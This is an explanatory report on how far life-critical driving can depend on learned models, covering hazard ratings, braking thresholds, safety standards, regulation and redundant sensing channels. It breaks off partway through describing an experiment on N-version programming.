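# Relying on machine learning in life-critical driving: which precautions to take and which dependencies to avoid

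## How people rely on learned models in cars

Cars now act on the output of learned models, which are software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. In some cars the model only sounds a warning. In others it steers, brakes and accelerates, and in more than a dozen American cities it does so with no driver on board. Advice, in the broad sense, is any model output that a person or another system acts on, whether a warning tone or a steering command. Some of that advice will be wrong. Whether anyone then gets hurt depends on the safeguards, which are anything meant to prevent harm when the model errs, such as a second sensor or a watching driver. The practical problem is to decide how much to rely on the model, given the safeguards that would still work if it failed.

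### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) on an unlit motorway, and another car is stopped in its lane with its lights off. At a firm deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the first car needs 75 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If its sensors first pick up a usable signal from the stopped car at 150 metres, braking must begin within 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. If braking begins one second too late, with 45 metres left, the car hits at about 19 metres per second (68 km/h).

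Several steps have to fit into those 2.5 seconds. Sensing comes first and is mostly physics and ordinary signal processing. Cameras record light, radar measures distance and relative speed from radio echoes, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Manufacturers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Tesla's cars use only cameras, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, while other driverless cars add radar or lidar.

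Recognition turns the raw readings into objects, such as a car in this lane, 140 metres ahead. Learned models, usually deep neural networks, do most of this recognition. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network to reduce its "loss", a score that adds up the network's mistakes on example data, including objects it missed, mislabelled or put in the wrong place. If a car has several kinds of sensor, a network can also merge their readings.

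Prediction, which estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, is also largely learned now, because traffic follows social conventions as well as the laws of motion. The broken-down car's position should be easy to predict once the system knows the car is stationary, but at 140 metres in the dark it looks much like a slow-moving car, and how hard to brake depends on which it is.

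The planning step then picks a path and a speed. Engineers can write this step as rules and optimisation, or train a model to do it. In the last step, conventional control software and hydraulics apply the brakes.

An error early in this chain carries through to the later stages. In 2018 a self-driving SUV that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies' account of the federal investigation, the perception software switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and braking started late. Each label implies a different guess about where she will move in the next few seconds, so when the label keeps changing, the planner has no stable path to brake for.

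Some manufacturers have merged most of the chain into one network, an "end-to-end" model that turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla's supervised system works this way, and Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026) reports that the same model also generates the picture of the surroundings on the screen. The screen therefore doesn't give the driver an independent check on the car. If the model misses the dead car, the picture may well leave it out too.

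### Three degrees of reliance

The same missed car has very different consequences depending on who is supposed to be driving.

Drivers rely least on a model that only gives them advice, such as a collision warning. The driver is still steering, has a foot near the brake and should be looking at the road. If the warning fails to sound, the driver is no worse off than in a car without one, unless years of correct warnings have taught them to look away. If it sounds at 150 metres, the driver has the full 2.5 seconds to react. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out the industry's usual scale of automation, excludes warning systems because a warning neither performs any of the driving nor changes the driver's role in it.

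In partial automation, Level 2 on the SAE scale, the car steers and controls its own speed, while the driver must watch and be ready to act at once. This is a bigger step than it sounds, because the driver can in principle correct any error but may not recognise a failure to brake in time. At 100 metres from a stationary car, a system that has missed the obstacle continues at full speed, just like one that is about to brake normally. A driver who waits to see whether the system will brake has less time left to do so. Drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, struck stationary cars at night in two fatal crashes in 2024.

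In driverless operation (Level 4), the car drives itself within stated conditions, and nobody on board is expected to intervene, or able to if the car has no controls. Remote staff may help, but mostly after a car has already stopped. Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026) reports that Tesla uses remote operators to move stranded driverless cars. A remote operator could not respond to an obstacle 2.5 seconds away unless they happened to be watching that car at that moment over a fast connection, so any correction has to come from equipment on board.

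Different people rely on the model at different levels of automation. A Level 2 driver has at least chosen to switch the system on. A driverless taxi's passenger relies on the model, and so do people in a broken-down car in the taxi's path, who had no say. The company that released the vehicle also relies on the model, because it has risked other people's safety on its judgement of how well the model drives.

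At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car alerts them, as with the Mercedes system certified in California and Nevada. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere in any conditions, but no company offers one.

Level 4 differs from Level 5 in having operating limits, which are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the designers built the system for. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". The most visible kind is a map boundary. The L.A. Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) describes a Los Angeles service area that covered 210 square miles before the additions it reports, and says the international airport is still outside it. Software can enforce such a boundary exactly because the car tracks its position. Weather limits are harder to enforce. Tesla's published guide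 for emergency crews, summarised in UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, lists motorways, city streets and rural roads at various times of day, and "moderate" rain, fog or snow. The system needs a way to detect when fog is no longer moderate, and if it relies on the same cameras that the fog is obscuring, the limit is weaker than it looks on paper.

A company can also design a car for a wider range of conditions than it currently permits. IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reported in November that Tesla did not yet let the Cybercab, its two-seat driverless car, run late at night.

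### Why learned models fail differently

Hand-written rules also make mistakes, and they make far more of them than learned models do when recognizing what is on the road. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, older methods that used visual features chosen by engineers got 26 percent wrong. Deep learning brought that below 3 percent. Automated driving in a city requires learned recognition, and the National Academies call machine learning already indispensable to the car industry. Learned models still make some errors, though, and the kind of errors they make is a problem.

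An engineer can read a rule such as "brake if distance divided by closing speed falls below three seconds", work out where it will fail (a parked car on the outside of a bend, say) and write a test for each case. Safety engineering relies on writing requirements first, then a design, then tests that trace back to the requirements. There is no complete requirement for "recognise a stopped car", because it would have to cover a car on its roof, a car half under a trailer and a car with a mattress on it. Developers use training examples in place of a specification, and the National Academies point out that no one can say precisely what those examples cover. Camera images contain so many pixels that every image is far from every other, and developers often train on data collected for another purpose.

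Performance can therefore be excellent on average and still drop sharply after a change that looks minor to a person. The National Academies give an example from drone racing, in which a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the course slightly, the human champions won easily. Deliberate tampering can cause similar failures. In 2018, researchers put a few designed stickers on stop signs, and a recognition model classified the signs as speed limit signs.

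The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, which researchers consider excellent, with standards for critical subsystems, which can require failure rates below one in a billion. They conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close this gap. The comparison is loose, because the ImageNet rate counts wrong labels on single photographs, while the standards cover failures of a whole subsystem, which engineers usually count per hour of operation. A car also gets many looks at the same obstacle. If each look had an independent 5 percent chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would happen about once in ten trillion tries, which would be rare enough to solve the problem.

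But the looks are not independent, because whatever makes the dead car hard to recognise in one frame (no lights, an odd angle, a dark colour) is still there in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. So the committee's conclusion is sounder than its arithmetic. Repeated looks protect against random noise but do very little in a situation the training data did not cover.

The last difference is that these failures are hard to detect. A broken wheel-speed sensor typically sends an implausible signal or none, and routine diagnostics catch it. A recognition model that misses a broken-down car produces the same output as it would for an empty road. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, but the score can be high even when the output is wrong. Engineers can't find the gaps by inspecting the network either, because nobody can yet tell from the numbers inside it which situations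 it will get wrong.

### Relying too much and too little

Because the model gives so little sign of its errors, much depends on the habits of the people around it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about language models, but it also reviews older research on automation. It distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from overreliance, which is a behavior. People trust when they are willing to be vulnerable because they expect things to go well. They overrely when they accept a wrong output or hand over a task that they should not.

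Drivers' trust in automation often doesn't match how much they rely on it. A driver may say in a survey that they distrust the automation and still answer a text message while it steers, because the message is urgent or the road is dull, while another may trust it completely and keep watching out of habit. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliance depends on workload and the wish to save time as well as on trust. Asking drivers how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will catch its mistakes, and measuring where they look is better.

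The opposite failure is underreliance. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called it disuse, and called overreliance misuse, in a 1997 typology that the field still uses. A driver who switches off automatic emergency braking after repeated false alarms reduces the risk of being hit from behind during a needless stop but accepts a larger one. Underreliance seldom makes the news because nobody reports the crash that a disabled system would have prevented, but a precaution does harm when it annoys drivers into disabling a good safeguard.

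Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance both as relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities and as accepting an output that turns out to be wrong. These definitions can conflict. Suppose a one-in-a-million error injures a passenger in a driverless taxi that good evidence shows is safer than a human driver. The passenger overrelied under the second definition, even though relying on the taxi was reasonable under the first. Someone who must decide in advance how far to rely on a system can only use the first definition, so the decision depends mainly on the evidence for what the system can do.

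### What is on the road in late 2026

Warnings and partial automation are common in new cars, and driverless taxis have become a sizeable business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 15 markets earlier this year, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its taxis began as conventional cars, to which the company added sensors and computers.

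On 10 August 2026, Amazon-owned Zoox started charging for rides in Las Vegas in cars with no steering wheel or pedals (L.A. Times, *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval*, 2026). It operates them under an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026).

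Tesla instead certified its Cybercabs itself as meeting every applicable federal standard, and began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. NHTSA opened an "audit query" the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the query will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla had simply judged certain standards not to apply to a car without manual controls. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no approval before sale, and the regulator investigates afterwards if something looks wrong.

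One obvious problem for Tesla's Cybercab is a rule that a foot control must operate the service brakes. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla could have certified the cars with temporary controls and then removed them. UA.News reported in November that Tesla had replied by the 30 October deadline and asked the agency to keep its answer confidential. At that time, NHTSA had not declared the Cybercab in breach of any standard.

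Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and has announced Miami for 10 December. It also plans to sell a few Cybercabs to private buyers this month, for use only inside its service areas. In *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, Levin quotes Musk admitting on 3 December that Tesla had not finished the software an owner needs to free a stuck car.

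The audit query concerns federal standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, so it will not determine how well the Cybercab drives. The United States has no performance standard for the software that replaces the driver. When NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on such a standard.

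## Decide what may depend on the model, and justify the limit

Until American regulators set such a standard, the carmaker decides first what a model may do alone. Engineers usually start from the possible harm and work back to the model. They list hazards, which are states of the car that can lead to a crash, such as approaching a pedestrian the software has not recognised.

*Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems with learned components, describes two ways to list hazards. Engineers can ask how each part's output might be wrong and what would follow, or they can start from a crash and look for everything that could have led to it. If a car hit a pedestrian, the cause might be a recognition error, a wrong prediction of where she was walking, a bug in the speed controller or worn brakes. Neither method finds a hazard that nobody has thought of, so records of real incidents are valuable. Koopman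 and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, collected several that an engineer might easily leave out. One robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the rear half and drove into it. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and in many of them the cars got in its crews' way. Stopping when the software can't interpret a scene may prevent a crash, but the stopped car may also block a fire engine.

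### Rating each hazard

The car industry usually rates hazards with three scores from ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and software faults in road vehicles. Severity (1 to 3) is how badly a crash would hurt people. Exposure (1 to 4) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability (1 to 3) is how hard it would be for the driver, or anyone else involved, to avoid the harm.

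The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the highest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. The level determines how rigorous the development must be, including which tests engineers run and what they document, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*.

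If a driverless car misses a pedestrian in a city, severity and exposure get their top scores, 3 and 4. Nobody can step in, so controllability also gets its worst score, 3, and the total is 10, or ASIL D. If the same software runs in a partially automated car and the manufacturer argues that at least 99 percent of drivers would brake in time, controllability falls to 1, the total to 8 and the level to B. The required rigour drops two levels because of a claim about drivers' attention, even though the software is no better. Drivers using BlueCruise have hit stationary cars, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of that claim.

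In a driverless car the controllability score can't come down, so the company has to reduce severity and exposure instead. It can lower severity by driving more slowly, and exposure by avoiding certain roads or driving only by day. Many operating limits are best understood as ways to compensate for having no driver.

The exposure score can understate the risk from a learned model. It lowers the rating for rare situations, which makes sense when a part fails at random. If a brake controller fails once in a million hours and the dangerous situation fills 1 percent of driving time, the two coincide about once in 100 million hours. But a recognition model may fail *because* the situation is rare. If a car meets an unlit, stationary vehicle once in 1,000 hours and the model misses one in ten, it misses one every 10,000 hours.

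### Faults, and designs that aren't good enough

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a bug that swaps left and right. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. Koopman and Widen give the example of a network that saw too few people in yellow clothing during training, and so doesn't recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic. In ISO 21448, the weakness is a "functional insufficiency" and the circumstance that exposes it (here, yellow clothes) is a "triggering condition". Engineers who follow the standard search for unknown dangerous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk reasonable.

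Most of the errors peculiar to learned models fall under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 still applies to the chip the network runs on and the code around it, so a developer needs both. Neither fits a neural network well. ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to bring the risk from software faults down to an acceptable level, and Salay and Czarnecki assessed how many of its methods engineers can apply to a learned model. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods are unusable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the network, almost all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply. Even so, a company that assigns an ASIL D duty to a network alone will struggle to produce the evidence ASIL D requires. It would do better to give the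 duty to another component or to narrow the operating limits until the rating falls.

Koopman and Widen also object that developers using ISO 26262 can judge hazards one at a time and never add up the risks. A thousand hazards that each cause harm once in 100 million hours will together cause harm once in 100,000 hours, which might be unacceptable even though each hazard passed on its own. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risks. Koopman and Widen also criticize ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can find enough of the unknown scenarios before release. Developers probably can't if the remaining danger is spread over a very large number of extremely rare scenarios.

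### When the car should brake

A hazard rating determines how carefully engineers must build the braking function, but they must also decide how high the model's confidence must be before the car brakes. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, counting the delay and the risk of a rear-end collision, and hitting a pedestrian does 10,000. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is there, and assume that braking would save the pedestrian.

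- If the car brakes, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 1, because the stop is wasted only when nobody is there.
- If it keeps going, the expected loss is *p* × 10,000.

Braking is better when 10,000*p* > 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* exceeds 1/10,001.

Companies use calculations of this kind. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) reproduces one from a Google patent, in which a driverless car is waiting behind a large truck at a junction and could move into the next lane to see the traffic signal better. In the patent, a collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, so its penalty is 2. If the true probability were 1 percent, the penalty would be 200.

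The same problem affects braking. Suppose the model estimates the chance of a pedestrian at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. Using the model's estimate, driving on has an expected loss of 0.1 and braking has a loss of about 1, so the car drives on. Using the true probability, driving on has an expected loss of 10, about ten times that of braking.

Overestimating the risk by the same factor does much less harm. If the model's figure is 1 in 1,000 and the truth is 1 in 100,000, the car brakes at a loss of about 1 when it could have accepted an expected loss of 0.1. That adds about 0.9 to the loss, compared with about 9 for the underestimate. A small doubt about the model's figure can also change the decision. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model's "1 in 100,000" is really 1 in 1,000, the average probability is about 1 in 9,200, and the car should brake.

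That much doubt is often reasonable for rare events. Training normally minimises the average error, and the National Academies point out that this gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. They want every learned component to have calibrated probabilities, meaning events it rates at 1 percent happen 1 percent of the time. Calibration is hardest to check for the very small probabilities that matter most here, because a developer needs a great many examples to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000.

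Caution is still not right in every case. A car that braked every time someone could imagine a 1 in 10 chance of a large underestimate would never move. The harm from braking also depends on the road. On a busy motorway, a sudden stop can kill people behind, so missing a pedestrian might be only 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The threshold for braking is then 1/101, and the car should keep its speed even if the true probability of a pedestrian is 1 in 1,000.

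The car can also take precautions short of stopping. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. Slowing is less disruptive than stopping, so a smaller probability of danger is enough to justify it.

### A test for refusing a dependency

Some dependencies should be ruled out before anyone estimates how likely they are to fail. A dependency falls in this group if three conditions all hold: its failure can cause danger, the same failure disables the safeguard against that danger, and no time remains for any other response. This test is the report's own and doesn't come from any standard.

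A driverless car travelling at 30 metres per second might use one camera network for both its planner and its emergency brake. If the network misses a broken-down car in the lane, the planner holds its speed, and the emergency brake does nothing because it receives the same output. Braking has to begin within 2.5 seconds and nobody on board can do it, so this dependency fails the test.

A mobile connection to remote staff can be an acceptable dependency, provided the car can pull over without it. If the connection drops while the car is waiting for advice about a closed road, the sensors and brakes still work, so the car can pull over and wait. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that came to a standstill in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the phone network. If a car can only stop in its lane until staff move it, losing the connection leaves it blocking the road,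 and staff can't move it remotely. There may not be time to clear the road another way before an approaching ambulance reaches it.

The third condition gives designers some margin. At 10 metres per second, the car with the single camera network needs about 8 metres to stop. If its sensors detect the broken-down car at 150 metres, about 14 seconds remain before it must brake. During that time, the image of the broken-down car grows and other safeguards have a chance to act.

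It is reasonable to accept a dependency that fails the test if there is good evidence that the failure is rare enough. Ordinary cars have many such dependencies. For example, ice under the tyres defeats the normal brakes and the emergency brakes together, usually with no time to do anything else. Depending on tyres is still reasonable because engineers can measure how they grip and everyone knows to slow down in frost. For a learned model, the claim that dangerous misses are rare enough is an estimate of a rare event, and the braking example shows how serious the consequences of a wrong estimate can be.

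### What makes the remaining risk acceptable

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". This leaves the hard part, deciding which risks are acceptable, to society, and people disagree about it.

One answer is to choose whatever leads to the fewest expected deaths. A common approach, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), is to aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning that the car is safer than human drivers, usually as measured by the rate of fatal crashes. The best argument for minimizing expected deaths is that it counts every life equally, including those of people who will never know that the technology saved them. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls a version of this argument perhaps the strongest one against research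 on the ethics of automated cars, since anything that slows the technology indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime.

Koopman and Widen reply with a hypothetical in which automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, in a region with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, total deaths would fall to 50 but pedestrian deaths would rise to 40. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. Judged by expected deaths, the region should accept the cars, because rejecting them would mean 50 more deaths a year. But 20 more pedestrians would die each year, and they didn't buy the cars, ride in them or agree to the added risk.

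A literal requirement of consent would also ban human driving, because pedestrians never agreed to it. It would even ban driving technology that made every pedestrian safer. A more defensible requirement is that a new technology should not put any group of road users at greater risk for the benefit of another. The hypothetical car clearly fails this requirement.

The standard of the careful human driver is based instead on what road users already owe one another. Someone hit by a driverless car can reasonably expect at least the care that the law demands of a person. One manufacturer had to recall a system it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and this standard explains the objection to such a system better than a count of deaths does. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study showed that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions, people would still see an unreasonable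 risk in a car built to break traffic law. But a machine can match careful drivers on average and still do things that no careful driver would. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath it.

British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Of these standards, only this one can still require improvements after a car has passed the human benchmark. Suppose an extra sensor costs $300 a car and would prevent 50 deaths over the life of a million cars, which is $6 million per death prevented. The maker couldn't justify leaving the sensor out by showing that its cars are already safer than human drivers. The principle is not enough by itself, because a car can be too dangerous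 for public roads even after its maker has taken every practicable precaution.

Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must meet, instead of a single quantity to optimise. That seems right for someone deciding what a model may do alone. The car should drive at least as well as a careful person and leave no group worse off, and its maker should take the precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm they prevent. Designs that meet these constraints can then be compared by expected deaths. Holding to the constraints can mean more deaths overall, as in the hypothetical region, where 50 more people die for every year spent fixing the danger to pedestrians.

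### Does waiting cost lives?

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, RAND, 2017) estimates how many lives could be lost by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. It sets out two of the 500 scenarios the researchers ran. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, take 40 years to reach 80 percent of American mileage, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Adoption is faster, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario.

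The result depends heavily on improvement after release. According to RAND's documentation, the model works out the consequences of the user's assumptions about how fast cars will improve and spread, and does not predict either rate. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. By a rough calculation, cars driving 80 percent of the miles would save about 3,000 lives a year if they stayed 10 percent safer, and nearly 27,000 if they became 90 percent safer. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from the improvement.

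Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster by driving more miles, and that widespread use is the quickest way to get those miles. Waymo's record since then suggests that far fewer miles may be enough. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules, Waymo's own peer-reviewed research found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. That distance is about 0.002 percent of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The figures come from one operator in a few cities and are for serious injuries rather than deaths. Still, Waymo got close to RAND's "nearly perfect" level with a small fleet inside tight operating limits. Its experience supports releasing cars gradually, a third option besides RAND's two scenarios, rather than waiting for perfection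 in the laboratory, because Waymo did need driverless cars on public roads.

Improvement also doesn't spread automatically from one company to another. If a careless developer releases early, its own cars may improve, but only if it investigates its mistakes, and its competitors may still learn nothing.

The other assumption is about how the public will react. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and concluded that the right time for release is probably when the technology is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, a reposted news story, Groves worried that an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years".

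Early release might provoke a backlash in which the country abandons driverless cars for good and saves nobody. Even if waiting carried no such risk, it would be the better choice on RAND's figures only if the chance of that backlash exceeded about 47 percent. A 20-year freeze would do less damage than permanent abandonment, because it would leave the country roughly where the waiting scenario puts it. So the backlash argument is weaker than it sounds, if the rest of the model is right.

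People do judge machines more harshly. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), a study of public comments sent to California's regulator, cites earlier research in which people expected more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. So far, though, only individual companies have been punished. Cruise, whose car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, no longer runs a taxi service, while Waymo's paid rides have grown about tenfold since May 2024.

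RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle developer, and said he had no influence on the work. More importantly, anyone can rerun the model with other assumptions.

The argument is strongest against a regulator who demands near-perfection everywhere before allowing any release. It is much weaker against an operating limit, such as keeping a model off unlit motorways until the car has a second way to detect stopped vehicles, because the cars keep driving and improving elsewhere.

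### What UK, UN and German texts require

The draft UN regulation on automated driving requires a system to be free of unreasonable risk. It also requires a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human ...", as quoted by the UK government. UN News (2026) reported that the rules were approved in June, but they are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

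The text leaves manufacturers considerable freedom. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely more on a company's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers must explain how they apply it, and no method is presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different definitions of a careful driver. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

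In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft in June 2026 and, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), took comments until 9 September.

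The draft sets the standard at equivalent, not higher. The government argues that this standard is above that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and that nobody could define or measure a higher one. It also rejected a numerical target, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. Instead, it proposes to judge cars by behaviour such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, and expects cars that behave carefully to make the roads safer overall. That is plausible for everyday driving but much less certain for rare errors, because a car can behave perfectly throughout an assessment that never includes the situation its model gets wrong.

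Under the British draft, cars should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The car that doubled pedestrian deaths would surely fail this test, but one that raised them by 3 percent while halving all other deaths might pass, depending on how ministers interpret "disproportionate".

German texts put more weight on the individual. The federal ethics commission's 2017 report is the usual source for the "positive risk balance" criterion, and Koopman and Widen complain that the industry tends to quote it and leave out the commission's other criteria. One of those prohibits a car from choosing victims by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Germany made that ban law in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless operation, and required the car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. The commission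 also held that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in them, which is the closest any of these texts comes to protecting bystanders who never consented.

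## Check the model with something that fails for different reasons

Under any of these standards, a carmaker has to make dangerous misses rarer than it can demonstrate with a single learned model. The usual method is to add a second channel, another route from the outside world to the brakes that can act when the first is wrong. The second channel might be another network, a radar, or conventional code that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. Its benefit depends mostly on how often both channels are wrong at the same time.

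Suppose each of two channels misses an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and the car brakes if either one detects it. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both miss, such as low sun. Those shared misses happen in 0.05 × 1/10,000 of encounters, or five in a million. The other misses coincide too rarely to change the total much. The pair therefore misses about 500 times as often as it would if the misses were independent, though still only one twentieth as often as a single channel. Cutting the unshared misses tenfold would leave the rate at almost exactly five in a million, so the effort should go into the shared causes.

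*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a more general formula. If each channel misses with a small probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the probability that both miss is about *ρp* + *p*². With a correlation of even 0.01, the pair misses at most about 100 times less often than one channel, however small *p* is.

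A company can't easily prove that the correlation is low, either. Showing that a channel misses less than once in 10,000 encounters takes about 37,000 encounters without a miss. By the same paper's formulas, showing that the correlation is also below 1 in 10,000 takes around 300 million encounters, about as many as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. A company therefore has to support a claim of independence largely by arguing that the channels fail for different reasons.

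### Tracing what two channels share

Engineers can start from the event they want to prevent, such as both channels missing a broken-down car, and list everything each channel needs to brake for the car. Anything on both lists could be a common cause of failure.

| Shared item | How one event could defeat both channels | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Mud covers the only forward camera | Add a different kind of sensor, mounted elsewhere |
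| Clock and calibration | A knock or a timing error puts the same object in two places | Let each channel brake on its own readings |
| Computer and power supply | A chip overheats or a fuse blows | Give each channel its own processor, supply and connection to the brakes |
| Training data | Neither network has seen a car on its roof | Collect the data separately, or use a detector that needs no training |
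| Labels | Annotators left overturned cars unmarked | Use different annotators and instructions |
| Software supplier | A faulty library goes into both | Use separate code, and update one channel at a time |
| Assumptions | Both teams assumed that nothing stands still on a motorway | Have the teams write their requirements independently |

Clock and calibration errors are easy to overlook. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) catalogued camera, lidar and radar faults by origin in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* and released 94 software routines for simulating them. When a vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, a timestamp error of a tenth of a second shifts a stationary car by 3 metres in the merged picture. A camera misaligned by one degree places a car 140 metres away about 2.4 metres to one side, which may be enough to put it in the next lane. Both errors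 can occur while every sensor is producing clean data. Gradual drift is especially hard to notice, because the system keeps running as the sensors' readings slowly diverge.

Their catalogue also includes combinations, such as a misaligned sensor in fog. They derived these by pairing single faults, so the list is useful for planning tests but doesn't show how often the combinations occur.

Some things outside the car can impair a camera and a lidar at once. Dark paint makes an unlit vehicle hard for a camera to detect at night, and surfaces that absorb laser light also weaken the pulses that return to a lidar.

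Two networks trained on the same data can learn the same error. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably learn the same shortcut, and test photographs from the same collection wouldn't reveal it. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to specify and collect the test data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are sound. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams all trained in the same field and overlook the same problems.

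### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, which run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

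Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

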